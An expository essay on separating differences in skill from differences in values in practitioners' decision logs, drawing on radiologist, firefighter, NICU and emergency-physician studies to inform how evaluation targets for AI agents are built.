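Practitioners with the same facts may act differently because they weigh the possible errors differently or because one of them judges cases more accurately. An engineer who worries more about outages will restart a router on weaker evidence than one who worries more about needless interruptions. Another engineer may be better at spotting which routers are about to fail.

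Anyone building an evaluation target needs to know whether a disagreement comes from differences in values or in skill. If the engineers differ in values, both actions may be defensible, and how an agent should then act is a separate problem. If they differ in skill, some of the logged actions are better answers to the same question than others, and the target should favor those. A record of who did what isn't enough to tell the two apart, but economists have found a way to do so when the log also records some outcomes.

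### Signals and thresholds

In the economists' model, a practitioner forms an impression, called the signal, of how likely a case is to need action, and acts whenever the signal is above a personal threshold. Skill is how well the signal separates cases that need action from cases that don't. The threshold reflects how bad the practitioner considers each kind of error, acting needlessly or failing to act when action is needed.

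If a doctor regards missing a disease as seven times as bad as treating a healthy patient, treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in eight. At exactly one in eight, the two choices have the same expected harm, because waiting has a 1/8 chance of an error of weight 7 and treating has a 7/8 chance of an error of weight 1. In general, if missing a disease is β times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + β).

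Two hypothetical doctors, A and B, each see 100 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. A flags 90 percent of the sick patients and 5 percent of the healthy ones. B flags 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the healthy.

| Per 100 patients | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged (of 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Healthy patients flagged (of 90) | 4.5 | 18 |
| Total diagnoses | 13.5 | 26 |
| Sick patients missed | 1 | 2 |

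B diagnoses almost twice as many patients and still misses twice as many. A difference in threshold alone cannot produce this. Lowering a threshold only adds patients to those already flagged, and each added patient either has the disease, which removes a miss, or doesn't, which leaves the misses unchanged. If B had A's skill and a lower threshold, B would miss one patient at most. Equal skill therefore requires that

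−1 ≤ (B's misses − A's misses) / (B's diagnoses − A's diagnoses) ≤ 0

Here the ratio is (2 − 1) / (26 − 13.5), or 0.08. A makes fewer errors of both kinds, so its results are better than B's no matter how serious one considers each kind of error.

The test can show that two people differ in skill, but not that they are equally skilled. A third doctor, C, who flagged 95 percent of the sick and 15 percent of the healthy would make 23 diagnoses and miss an average of 0.5 sick patients. Comparing C with A gives a ratio of about −0.05. C might have A's skill and a lower threshold, or might be somewhat more or less skilled than A.

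Skill also affects where a sensible doctor sets the threshold. Suppose the signals from sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, and A and B both consider a miss seven times as bad as a false alarm. Each would then diagnose any patient who seemed to have more than a one-in-eight chance of disease. A would diagnose about 15 patients in 100 and B about 22, because B's impressions are vaguer and many patients whom A could confidently clear would still seem to B to be above that threshold. The pattern reverses when skill is very low. A doctor with no skill would give every patient the average 10 percent chance, which is below one in eight, and would diagnose nobody.

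Requiring B to diagnose at A's rate would therefore not help B's patients. On the same assumptions, cutting B's diagnoses from 26 to 13.5 would avoid about 11 false alarms but raise B's misses from 2 to nearly 4, which is a net loss if a miss counts seven times as much as a false alarm.

### Radiologists and pneumonia

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) applied this reasoning to about 4.7 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read between 1999 and 2015. The X-rays came from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration.

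Hospitals usually sent each X-ray to whichever radiologist was on call, so radiologists who worked in the same place at similar times should have received similar patients on average. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. The researchers adjusted for the hour, weekday, month and location of each visit, then checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed it often. Because a small imbalance remained, the researchers repeated the main analysis in the 44 of 104 hospital groups where patients' ages showed no significant imbalance between radiologists.

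They counted a case as missed when a patient had no pneumonia diagnosis around the time of the X-ray but received one between 12 hours and 10 days later. This works because untreated pneumonia generally becomes apparent. False alarms can't be identified the same way, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. Radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more, with about 29 extra misses for every 100 extra diagnoses, and about 34 in the 44 better-balanced hospital groups. If all the radiologists had been equally skilled, 100 extra diagnoses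 would have meant between 0 and 100 *fewer* misses.

Differences between patients explain little of this. In the better-balanced groups, the patients' recorded characteristics predicted only about 2 extra misses per 100 extra diagnoses. Chan and colleagues also controlled for every one of the 1,024 combinations of ten sets of patient characteristics, and none brought the result near zero.

To estimate how much skill mattered, the researchers fitted a full version of the threshold model, which measures skill as the correlation between a radiologist's signal and the patient's true condition. The average correlation was 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist acted as though a miss were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and most were fairly close to that figure. In one simulation, giving every radiologist the same skill cut the variation in diagnosis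 rates by 39 percent and the variation in miss rates by 78 percent. In another, having them all weigh misses against false alarms in the same way cut the variation in diagnosis rates by 29 percent and had no significant effect on the variation in miss rates. Because the simulations were separate, the percentages need not add up to 100.

The less skilled radiologists mostly had lower thresholds, for the same reason as B. In *Missed diagnoses*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's account of the study, Gentzkow says it takes "a very good doctor to know when not to do things." Radiologists who were older or specialized more in chest X-rays tended to be more skilled. The skilled ones also spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones, so some of the skill the model measures may be effort.

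The researchers then simulated several policies and scored each on a scale where 0 is current practice and 1 is no errors, counting each miss as 6.7 false alarms.

| Simulated change | Score (standard error) | Misses per 100 true cases | False alarms per 100 true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 0 | 19.4 | 126.8 |
| Best single threshold for everyone | −0.002 (0.015) | 20.0 | 123.2 |
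| Best threshold for each level of skill | 0.004 (0.020) | 19.2 | 127.1 |
| Least skilled quarter raised to the 25th percentile | 0.059 (0.016) | 17.5 | 123.9 |
| Less skilled half raised to the median | 0.144 (0.027) | 15.3 | 116.9 |
| Two radiologists' signals combined | 0.348 (0.024) | 10.8 | 94.7 |

Chan and colleagues describe the single threshold as reducing welfare, but the estimated loss is far smaller than its standard error. It seems safer to conclude that a uniform guideline would have no noticeable effect, while even a modest improvement in skill would help. The comparison also favors skill, because the simulation ignores the cost of improving it and the last row assumes that two colleagues' errors are unrelated. The simulation also treats the radiologists' average view of how bad each kind of error is as society's view. If society's view were very different, moving everyone's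 threshold could do more good than training.

If an agent reads X-rays better than most radiologists but weighs missed diagnoses against false positives the same way, these estimates imply that it should usually diagnose fewer patients than they do. An evaluator who scored the agent on how closely it matched the radiologists' recorded diagnosis rate would then penalize it for its greater skill.

### What the method assumes

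The comparison between A and B is misleading if they see different kinds of patients. Suppose B had exactly A's skill and threshold but worked where 20 percent of patients have the disease. B would then make 22 diagnoses per 100 patients and miss 2, while A makes 13.5 and misses 1, so B would look less skilled only because of the patients. Many organizations send their hardest cases to their most trusted people, so in an ordinary log the best practitioners may look like the worst. Arrangements such as an on-call rota avoid this problem, and a developer should look for an arrangement like this before comparing practitioners.

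The method also needs an observable outcome after at least one of the two actions. If nobody recorded which of the routers left alone later failed, there is no miss rate to compare. Even with good records, some misses go unnoticed. In the radiologist study, a miss was counted only if the patient came back to a veterans' facility and got the right diagnosis there. If some radiologists' patients were less likely to return, those radiologists would seem more skilled than they were. Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once with patients who relied heavily on the veterans' system and once counting only misses that led to a hospital admission, and their main findings held.

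These two conditions are enough to reject equal skill, but estimating each person's skill and threshold requires more assumptions. The researchers assumed that the signals follow bell-shaped distributions and that all the radiologists can be ranked on a single scale of skill, though one doctor may be better at recognizing pneumonia and another at ruling it out. They also estimated that 2.6 percent of at-risk patients without pneumonia on the first visit developed it afterward, and treated about a third of the X-rays as unrelated to pneumonia. With these adjustments, the raw calculation gave 597 of the 3,199 radiologists an impossible detection rate of over 100 percent, which the team capped at 100. These impossible rates have little effect on the overall pattern, but they are a reason not to use such figures to rate individuals.

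An earlier abstract of *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) described skill and preferences as identifiable from such data. By September, a revision more cautiously called them "partially identified," meaning that the data narrow down the answer but don't always settle it.

The word "preferences" also covers more than values. A radiologist with an unusual threshold may see the harm of a missed diagnosis differently from most colleagues, fear a lawsuit, or be wrong about their own ability. The model can't distinguish these explanations because they lead to the same decisions. *Doctor Decision-Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2026) reviews the research using a wider model that includes beliefs and incentives as well as skill. It also lists time pressure and the influence of colleagues among the things that affect decisions.

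Practitioners can also differ in more than one kind of skill. In a study of cesarean deliveries, *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2016) distinguished skill in deciding whether to operate from skill in operating. Doctors who decide better perform fewer cesareans on low-risk mothers and more on high-risk ones. Doctors who operate better have reason to perform more on all mothers, because they operate more safely. A high rate may therefore be right for a skilled surgeon but wrong for an agent that would pass the work to someone else.

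### Why behavior alone cannot reveal goals

The radiologist study assumes that radiologists are trying to diagnose pneumonia in everyone who has it and nobody else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores everything the person might do in each situation by how much they want to do it. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those wants into behavior. An observer sees the behavior but neither the reward function nor the planner.

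Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof is almost trivial, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the person wants.

Doctor B's record, for example, has at least three explanations:

- B wants to find sick patients and reads X-rays poorly.
- B wants to flag exactly the patients B flags, and does so perfectly.
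- B wants to avoid flagging exactly those patients, and gets every decision backward.

All three can be made to predict everything B will ever do, so watching B for longer won't help. The problem remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, where the observer knows how the person would act in every situation.

The paper's main argument is that choosing the simplest explanation favors the wrong ones, the second and third, even though they seem contrived. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together. The second explanation needs only a description of B's behavior and a few more lines of code. So does the third, because reversing both the goal and the planner takes very little code. The sensible explanation needs extra information, because it has to specify which mistakes B makes and how large they are in each situation.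 Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, with arguments but no proof. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

They respond by adding assumptions. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For practitioners, the obvious assumptions are usually safe, such as that radiologists would rather not miss pneumonia.

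More detailed assumptions are riskier. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies computer methods that infer goals from behavior. Most of these methods assume that people choose the best action apart from some random error, but people also make systematic errors, for instance in how they treat risk or delay. Researchers have built more realistic models of such errors and have tried to learn the errors from data, but learning them proved difficult. Skalse and Abate think no model of human behavior will be free of error, so it matters how badly a small mistake in the model distorts the inferred goal. A developer can get some idea of this by fitting the same log under several assumptions about practitioners' mistakes and keeping only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

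Outcomes help, but only together with an assumption about goals. The observer in the theorem already knows how the world responds to every action, so outcome data alone would not rule out any of the three explanations for B's behavior. The data show which patients had pneumonia, but this is evidence about B's skill only if we assume that B wanted to find those patients.

An evaluator could also ask practitioners what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this is enough, because people's accounts of their own values change with trivial things like the order of the questions, and people tend not to see their own biases. An answer is also behavior, and it is evidence about goals only if the person is honest and self-aware. These assumptions are mild when the question is narrow. For example, if an engineer says that one outage is as bad as twenty needless restarts, the evaluator can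 compare that figure with the threshold in the log. If the two differ widely, the evaluator should look more closely at the engineer's signals, self-knowledge or incentives.

Another possible approach is to look at how someone reached a decision. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice calls when she could have folded. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confident play that his hand is stronger. She makes the same call for either reason, but bases it on different information. A log of what practitioners looked at before acting therefore contains evidence about their goals that a log of actions lacks, although interpreting it also requires assumptions.

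### Inferring values from medical dilemmas

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tried to measure values directly. Their instrument, ValuePrism, has 50 medical dilemmas, each with two recommendations that a reasonable physician might make. It uses four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to others). In one dilemma, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

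A language model drafted 110 cases from the medical literature. Physicians reviewed them, rejected 60, and edited about half of the remaining 50. Twenty-five US physicians then chose between two options in each case. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.244), and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. The team picked dilemmas in which values conflict, so these figures, like those from the stroke audit, don't represent ordinary practice.

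To infer values from the choices, the researchers labeled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral (0) toward each value. Subtracting one option's labels from the other's gives a difference Δ for each value, between −2 and 2. They then fitted four weights *w* to the choices across all 50 cases:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = *w*(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + the same product for each of the other three values

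In an invented case, option 1 promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, option 2 does the reverse, and both are neutral on the other values. Option 1 therefore scores 2 points higher on autonomy and 2 points lower on nonmaleficence. If 80 percent of physicians choose option 1, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are about 1.39, so the weight on autonomy must exceed the weight on nonmaleficence by about 0.69. One case gives only this gap, but 50 cases with different conflicts are enough to estimate all four weights. A final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

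The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7 percent. The team tested 12 language models, and eight had profiles at least as close to the group's as most individual physicians' were. The other four, including the since superseded GPT-5.2, gave autonomy between 6 and 13 percent. The models also answered far more uniformly than the panel. When asked the same question ten times, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in about 82 percent of the cases, even though physicians split on many of them.

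The formula has no term for skill, so it treats every systematic difference in choices as a difference in values. Suppose two physicians care equally about autonomy and safety, but one thinks the psychiatric patient is likely to attempt suicide and the other doesn't. They will choose differently, and if the second physician often underestimates such risks, the fitted weights will show a strong commitment to autonomy. Chandak and colleagues reduced this problem by giving everyone the same facts and two plausible options, but a physician still has to predict what each option would lead to. There are no outcomes to check those predictions against, so the test that exposed the radiologists' differences in skill isn't available.

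Inconsistency causes a similar confusion. A physician who answered at random would tend to have weights near zero, and so a nearly even split among the four values, much like one who cared about all four equally. The team could not rule out equal weights for 14 of the 25 physicians. Some of them may hold balanced values and others may have answered erratically, but it is impossible to tell which without repeated cases.

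The forced choice between two options also leaves out much of what physicians do. They can call a colleague, order a test, talk to the family again or negotiate a compromise. The cases rule out these alternatives to make the answers comparable. The answers therefore show what physicians would do if they had only two options, and two physicians who chose differently might both have preferred to wait an hour and talk to the patient again. An agent trained on such answers could learn to pick one of the options presented when a good practitioner would look for another. In a test run only on the language models, the team removed the instruction to choose, and the models still picked one of the two options about 99 percent of the time.

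The accuracy of the weights also depends on the value labels, and physicians disagree about those too. Eight physicians relabeled the cases without seeing the original labels, and pairs of them agreed on 59 percent of the labels on average. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.527. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all, and few were about whether an option promoted or violated it.

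When the team refitted the models' profiles with the new labels, the ranking of models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same. But only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only 2 kept all four values in the same order. The instrument is therefore better at detecting that a decision-maker chooses differently from others than at identifying which value is responsible. A developer could reasonably use it to find an agent whose choices fall outside the physicians' range, but should be wary of using it to conclude that the agent puts justice ahead of autonomy.

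## When experience makes practitioners worth following

Economists could compare the radiologists' skill because some of the patients whose pneumonia they missed came back. Many logs don't record such outcomes, but a developer can still ask whether a line of work gives people a fair chance to become good at it. Psychologists in the field of naturalistic decision making have studied this, mostly by observing experienced people at work and interviewing them about it.

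The field took shape in 1989, when about 30 researchers met in Dayton, Ohio. They studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others who act under time pressure in changing situations. They had learned little about such people from laboratory experiments, which often gave unfamiliar problems to novices.

### How fire commanders decide

The psychologist Gary Klein had begun with fire commanders a few years earlier. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They expected to hear about hard choices, and they identified 156 decision points, moments when more than one course of action was possible.

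In 127 of the 156 cases, the officer recognized a familiar type of situation and took the action that went with it. Officers compared options in fewer than 12 percent of cases, and nearly half of those came from a single week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike anything the local crews had seen. Most of the decisions took less than a minute. When the interviewers asked what else the officers could have done, the officers usually couldn't think of anything, and the interviewers had to suggest options that a novice might try.

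Klein called this pattern recognition-primed decision making. The model, as he describes it in a chapter of Klein, Orasanu and colleagues' *Decision Making in Action* (1993), has these steps:

1. The person recognizes the situation as a familiar type. This brings to mind sensible goals, the cues to watch, what should happen next, and a typical action.
2. The person takes that typical action as the first option.
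3. If there is time, the person imagines carrying it out in this particular situation.
4. If it would work, the person does it. If it has a flaw, the person adjusts it, or moves on to the next most typical action if the flaw can't be fixed.
5. If events don't go as expected, the person reconsiders what type of situation it is.

In one incident, a commander arrived at a four-story apartment building and saw through a basement window that a laundry chute was on fire. There was no smoke outside, so he judged that the fire had just started and that his crews could get above it. He sent them to the first and second floors with hoses, but they reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander walked back to the front of the building, saw smoke coming from under the roof, and realized that the fire had reached the top. This was now a different type of situation, with a different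 typical action. He stopped the attack on the fire, started a search for residents and called for a second unit, all without ever comparing two plans. Everyone got out, though the fire gutted the building.

Mental simulation can also eliminate an option. A team fighting a forest fire planned to move its crews along a key road, until someone pointed out that a slight change in the wind could bring the fire across it. The team switched to a less convenient road.

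The evidence for the model has limits. The fire study relied on officers' memories, some more than five years old, and the researchers did not formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. Later studies found good agreement between classifiers but less use of recognition, which accounted for 58 percent of nonroutine decisions by expert fire commanders, 46 percent by novices, 60 percent by design engineers and 42 percent by tank platoon leaders in their first days of training. These studies counted a decision as a comparison if there was any sign of weighing two options, so they may understate recognition. Even so, experienced people do compare options some of the time. Klein found comparison more common when people had to justify their choice or when different groups disagreed about what to do.

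The fire study also examined how the officers decided, not whether their decisions were right. A fast, confident decision can fit the model and still be a bad one, and the researchers noticed errors of judgment in some incidents.

### What a log leaves out

If practitioners often take the first option that seems workable, the logged action may not be the best one, even in the practitioner's own opinion. Suppose an engineer restarts a router, while an agent given the same case reroutes the traffic. The engineer may never have thought of rerouting, but marking the agent wrong would assume that the engineer had considered it and rejected it. Two engineers may also log different actions because their past work brought different options to mind first, and each might accept the other's action on seeing it.

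For many tasks a workable action is good enough, and waiting for the best one would do more harm than good. Klein gives a military exception. Planners who try to predict the enemy's next move need to find the worst thing the enemy could do, and settling on the first plausible answer can make them overlook worse possibilities.

Logs also tend to omit the cues behind an action. In another of the fires, an officer led his crew into a house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense," but Klein and colleagues concluded that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water,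 which normally go together.

An ordinary incident log would contain the address, the crew, the time and the order to evacuate. An agent could not learn from it when to evacuate, because the log omits the heat, the quiet and the failure of the water. Worse, the agent might associate evacuation with a recorded detail that had nothing to do with the decision. The most important cue was something that didn't happen, and few logs have a place for that. A log of the forest fire would show crews taking the worse of two open roads, with no mention of the wind.

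Even locating the decisions in a log can be hard. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), written for people who train practitioners, notes that meaningful decision points are difficult to define when one action simply follows another. Logs also leave out the times a practitioner considered an action and rejected it, or deliberately waited. An evaluator who tests an agent only at points where someone acted will not learn whether the agent holds back when it should.

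### Recovering the missing cues

Researchers can recover some of these cues through cognitive task analysis, a group of interview methods for finding out what skilled people notice and how they use it. The fire study used an early version. Each officer first described one incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then built a timeline and went through it with him, asking at each decision point what he had seen, what else he could have done and how much experience someone would need to read the signs. Asking about a real incident is more useful than asking for rules, because a rule like "leave if the roof is about to collapse" helps only someone who can already tell when that is about to happen.

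Kahneman and Klein describe the best-known success in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them about specific infants and assembled a list of cues and patterns. Some of these were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training program.

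A sign of infection can be reversed in newborns. *Tackling Neonatal Sepsis* (2023), a later medical review, reports that newborns with a serious infection more often have a low temperature than a fever, though it does not link this sign to the nurses' list. An agent that had learned about infection from adult records could draw the wrong conclusion from a cold baby.

Some cues are patterns over time. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes how nurses detect necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. Each of its early signs is likely to appear at some point in any infant's stay, so a single sign means little. Experienced nurses follow small changes and notice when several begin to cluster. A log that stores only the infant's condition at the moment of the decision would miss this pattern, even if it recorded every sign correctly.

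These interviews produce good hypotheses about cues, but they don't prove that the cues work. People can't always explain their own decisions accurately, and they are more likely to remember the infant they were right to worry about than the ten who turned out to be fine. A developer should check a cue from an interview against cases in which nothing was wrong. If the cue passes, the developer can start logging it or build it into test cases. Burke and Hendry describe a similar plan for people in *Decision making on the London incident ground*, using interviews about real fires to develop simulations for assessing fire officers.

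### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Klein had spent his studying people whose intuitions were impressively right. They expected to disagree, but after working together for several years they found that they mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein start from the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. They conclude that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next or to how an action turns out. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

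A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and fire commanders see many fires, so an experienced commander's hunch is worth taking seriously. A stock trader's hunch deserves less trust, because if public information could predict a stock's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Cues can be useful even when they don't make outcomes certain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but recognizing favorable bets still improves their results over time.

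An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau fits this account fairly well. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. He found poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group's work had more predictable outcomes and better feedback, among other differences.

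Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked." One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

This case shows a risk of relying on logged outcomes. The physician's records would have shown accurate predictions, and an agent trained on them would have scored well by making the same predictions. A milder version could easily occur in network operations. If an engineer restarts a router at every congestion alarm and the alarm always clears, the log will show a perfect record, even if every alarm would have cleared without the restart.

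Feedback may also reveal only one kind of error. The radiologists could find out about their misses, but rarely about their false alarms. Someone who learns only from misses will tend to become more cautious, whether or not more caution is warranted.

Both conditions apply to particular tasks, and most jobs include many tasks. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid customer bills but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. A developer should therefore judge an engineer's log task by task. The engineer may be excellent at diagnosing live faults, where the result is visible in minutes, and poor at forecasting how much capacity the network will need in two years.

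Practitioners' confidence is not a reliable guide to when their judgment can be trusted. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate. By contrast, the weather forecasters and engineers Klein had studied usually declined to judge matters outside their competence, perhaps because their mistakes came to light quickly and had direct consequences. Before giving more weight to confident experts, a developer should check whether the confident ones in that field are right more often.

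### Two standards of expertise

The word "expert" can imply either of two standards. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually compare practitioners with the best of their peers, whom they find by asking colleagues and looking at past successes. If firefighters agree that a fire would have done less damage under one captain than under another, the first captain counts as an expert. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare practitioners with the best possible use of the information they had, often represented by a statistical formula.

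A clinician can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgment with formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the people did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. In some studies, a statistical model of a judge's past decisions has outperformed the judge. Kahneman and Klein caution that most of the tasks in the review had weak or noisy cues, which a formula can use more consistently than a person can. People usually find strong cues when feedback is good.

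An agent can reasonably imitate the best practitioners if they do about as well as a good formula would. If the formula does much better, an agent that copies them will make avoidable errors. But the comparison is fair only when the practitioners and the formula have the same information. For example, a formula based on the incident log would have provided no basis for ordering the crew out of the burning house.

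The peer standard also has a weakness, because colleagues may be judging reputation or eloquence. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars but can't predict anything. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, likewise warns against treating experience as expertise, noting that some self-proclaimed experts convince others of their abilities while doing no better than chance. He suggests that one sign of real experts is that they are still thinking about their last mistake.

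### Ranking practitioners without an answer key

It would be useful to have a measure of skill that needs neither outcomes nor reputation. As *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out, correct answers are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts in the first place. The paper explores a measure called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, or CWS. The idea is that experts should respond differently to cases that differ and similarly to the same case when they see it again:

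CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

In an invented example, three engineers rate the urgency of three alarms from 0 to 10, and rate them again some weeks later. Alarm 1 is harmless, alarm 2 is moderately serious, and alarm 3 comes from a router that is about to fail.

| Engineer | Alarm 1 | Alarm 2 | Alarm 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
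| Dan | 3, 7 | 2, 6 | 4, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Eve | 8, 10 | 4, 6 | 0, 2 | 32 | 2 | 16 |

Discrimination is the variance of an engineer's average ratings for each alarm, multiplied by the number of times the engineer rated each alarm. Cara's averages are 2, 5 and 8, which have a variance of 9, and she rated each alarm twice, so her discrimination is 18. Inconsistency is the variance between the two ratings of the same alarm, averaged over the alarms. Each of Cara's pairs differs by 2 points, which gives a variance of 2. (Both variances divide by one less than the number of values.) Her ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is 18/2, or 9.

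Dan barely distinguishes the alarms and changes his ratings a lot, so his ratio is low. Someone answering at random would typically have a ratio around 1, though three alarms are far too few for a reliable estimate.

Eve has the highest ratio but the worst judgment. She rates alarms by the router's age, which is unrelated to the risk of failure on this network, and she gets the order of these three cases exactly backward. Her ratio is high because she applies her rule firmly and consistently, but the ratio, like a noise audit, cannot detect bias.

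Lee et al. (2012) report that researchers have used discrimination and consistency to assess people in livestock judging, auditing, hiring, medicine, and oil and gas. Personnel selectors are on Shanteau's list of professionals who perform poorly, yet a selector could score well on both measures just by having a firm opinion about what a good candidate looks like.

The ratio is therefore better for ruling people out than for choosing whom to follow. Dan's ratings contain too much occasion noise to make a good target. To choose between Cara and Eve, a developer needs data on outcomes, or at least a reason to believe that one of them uses valid cues.

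### Adaptive expertise in a children's emergency room

A recent study suggests that comparing practitioners with one another can make expertise look like inconsistency. For *Pediatric Emergency Care Variation*, Sartori, Watsjold and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 emergency physicians at one children's hospital. The department's data showed that the physicians differed substantially in how often they admitted children with asthma attacks, even after adjusting for how ill the children were. The researchers chose four physicians with high admission rates, four with average rates and three with low rates.

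The physicians described many influences that the adjustment did not cover, including whether the family was used to managing asthma at home, how experienced the respiratory therapist was, how full the hospital was and what time it was. Sartori and colleagues call this adaptive expertise, the ability to adjust to unusual situations, and distinguish it from routine expertise, the ability to do standard tasks well. They argue that adaptive expertise should produce less uniform results, so that practice variation "should be expected or even applauded," and that aggregate data can make this variation look like a fault.

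The argument works for differences between individual children, but it needs further evidence to work for differences between physicians' averages. Suppose a quarter of the children need admission once everything is considered, and every physician recognizes exactly which ones. A physician who sees 100 children drawn at random will admit between 17 and 33 of them about 95 percent of the time. Adapting perfectly to each child doesn't widen that range. Larger differences arise only if physicians see different children, work under different conditions, or respond differently to the same facts.

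Chance could explain part of the gap, since physicians needed only 20 asthma patients in six months to qualify for the study. With 20 patients, the same perfect physicians would usually admit anywhere from 10 to 45 percent. Working conditions could explain more of the gap. Some of those interviewed objected that colleagues worked different kinds of shifts, and a physician who mostly works nights may have good reason to decide differently. But some of the influences they described are hard to count as expertise. One physician acknowledged being more inclined to reassess a child early and send them home toward the end of a shift. Another suspected that decisions at night were quicker and based on less information.

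The physicians' feedback is also one-sided. Several learned from "bouncebacks," children who returned after going home. One said frequent bouncebacks would be a sign of admitting too few children, and another had begun giving steroids more readily because the children who came back seemed to be the ones who hadn't received them. Physicians get no comparable signal when an admitted child would have been fine at home. Unnecessary admissions matter too, because a hospital stay can expose patients to infections and other harm (*Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, 2024).

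Sartori and colleagues did not measure how the children fared, so their interviews cannot show which physicians were adapting well. A better test would compare physicians who work the same shifts at the same site and receive patients by quasi-random assignment, as in the radiologist study. *Applying an implementation science lens to understand physician-level variation* (2025) uses this kind of assignment in the general medicine wards of six hospitals, where an on-call doctor assigns new patients to physicians. If the differences in asthma admissions remained under those conditions, researchers could compare return visits and serious complications. If the children treated by high-admitting physicians did no better, it would be hard to call the extra admissions expertise.

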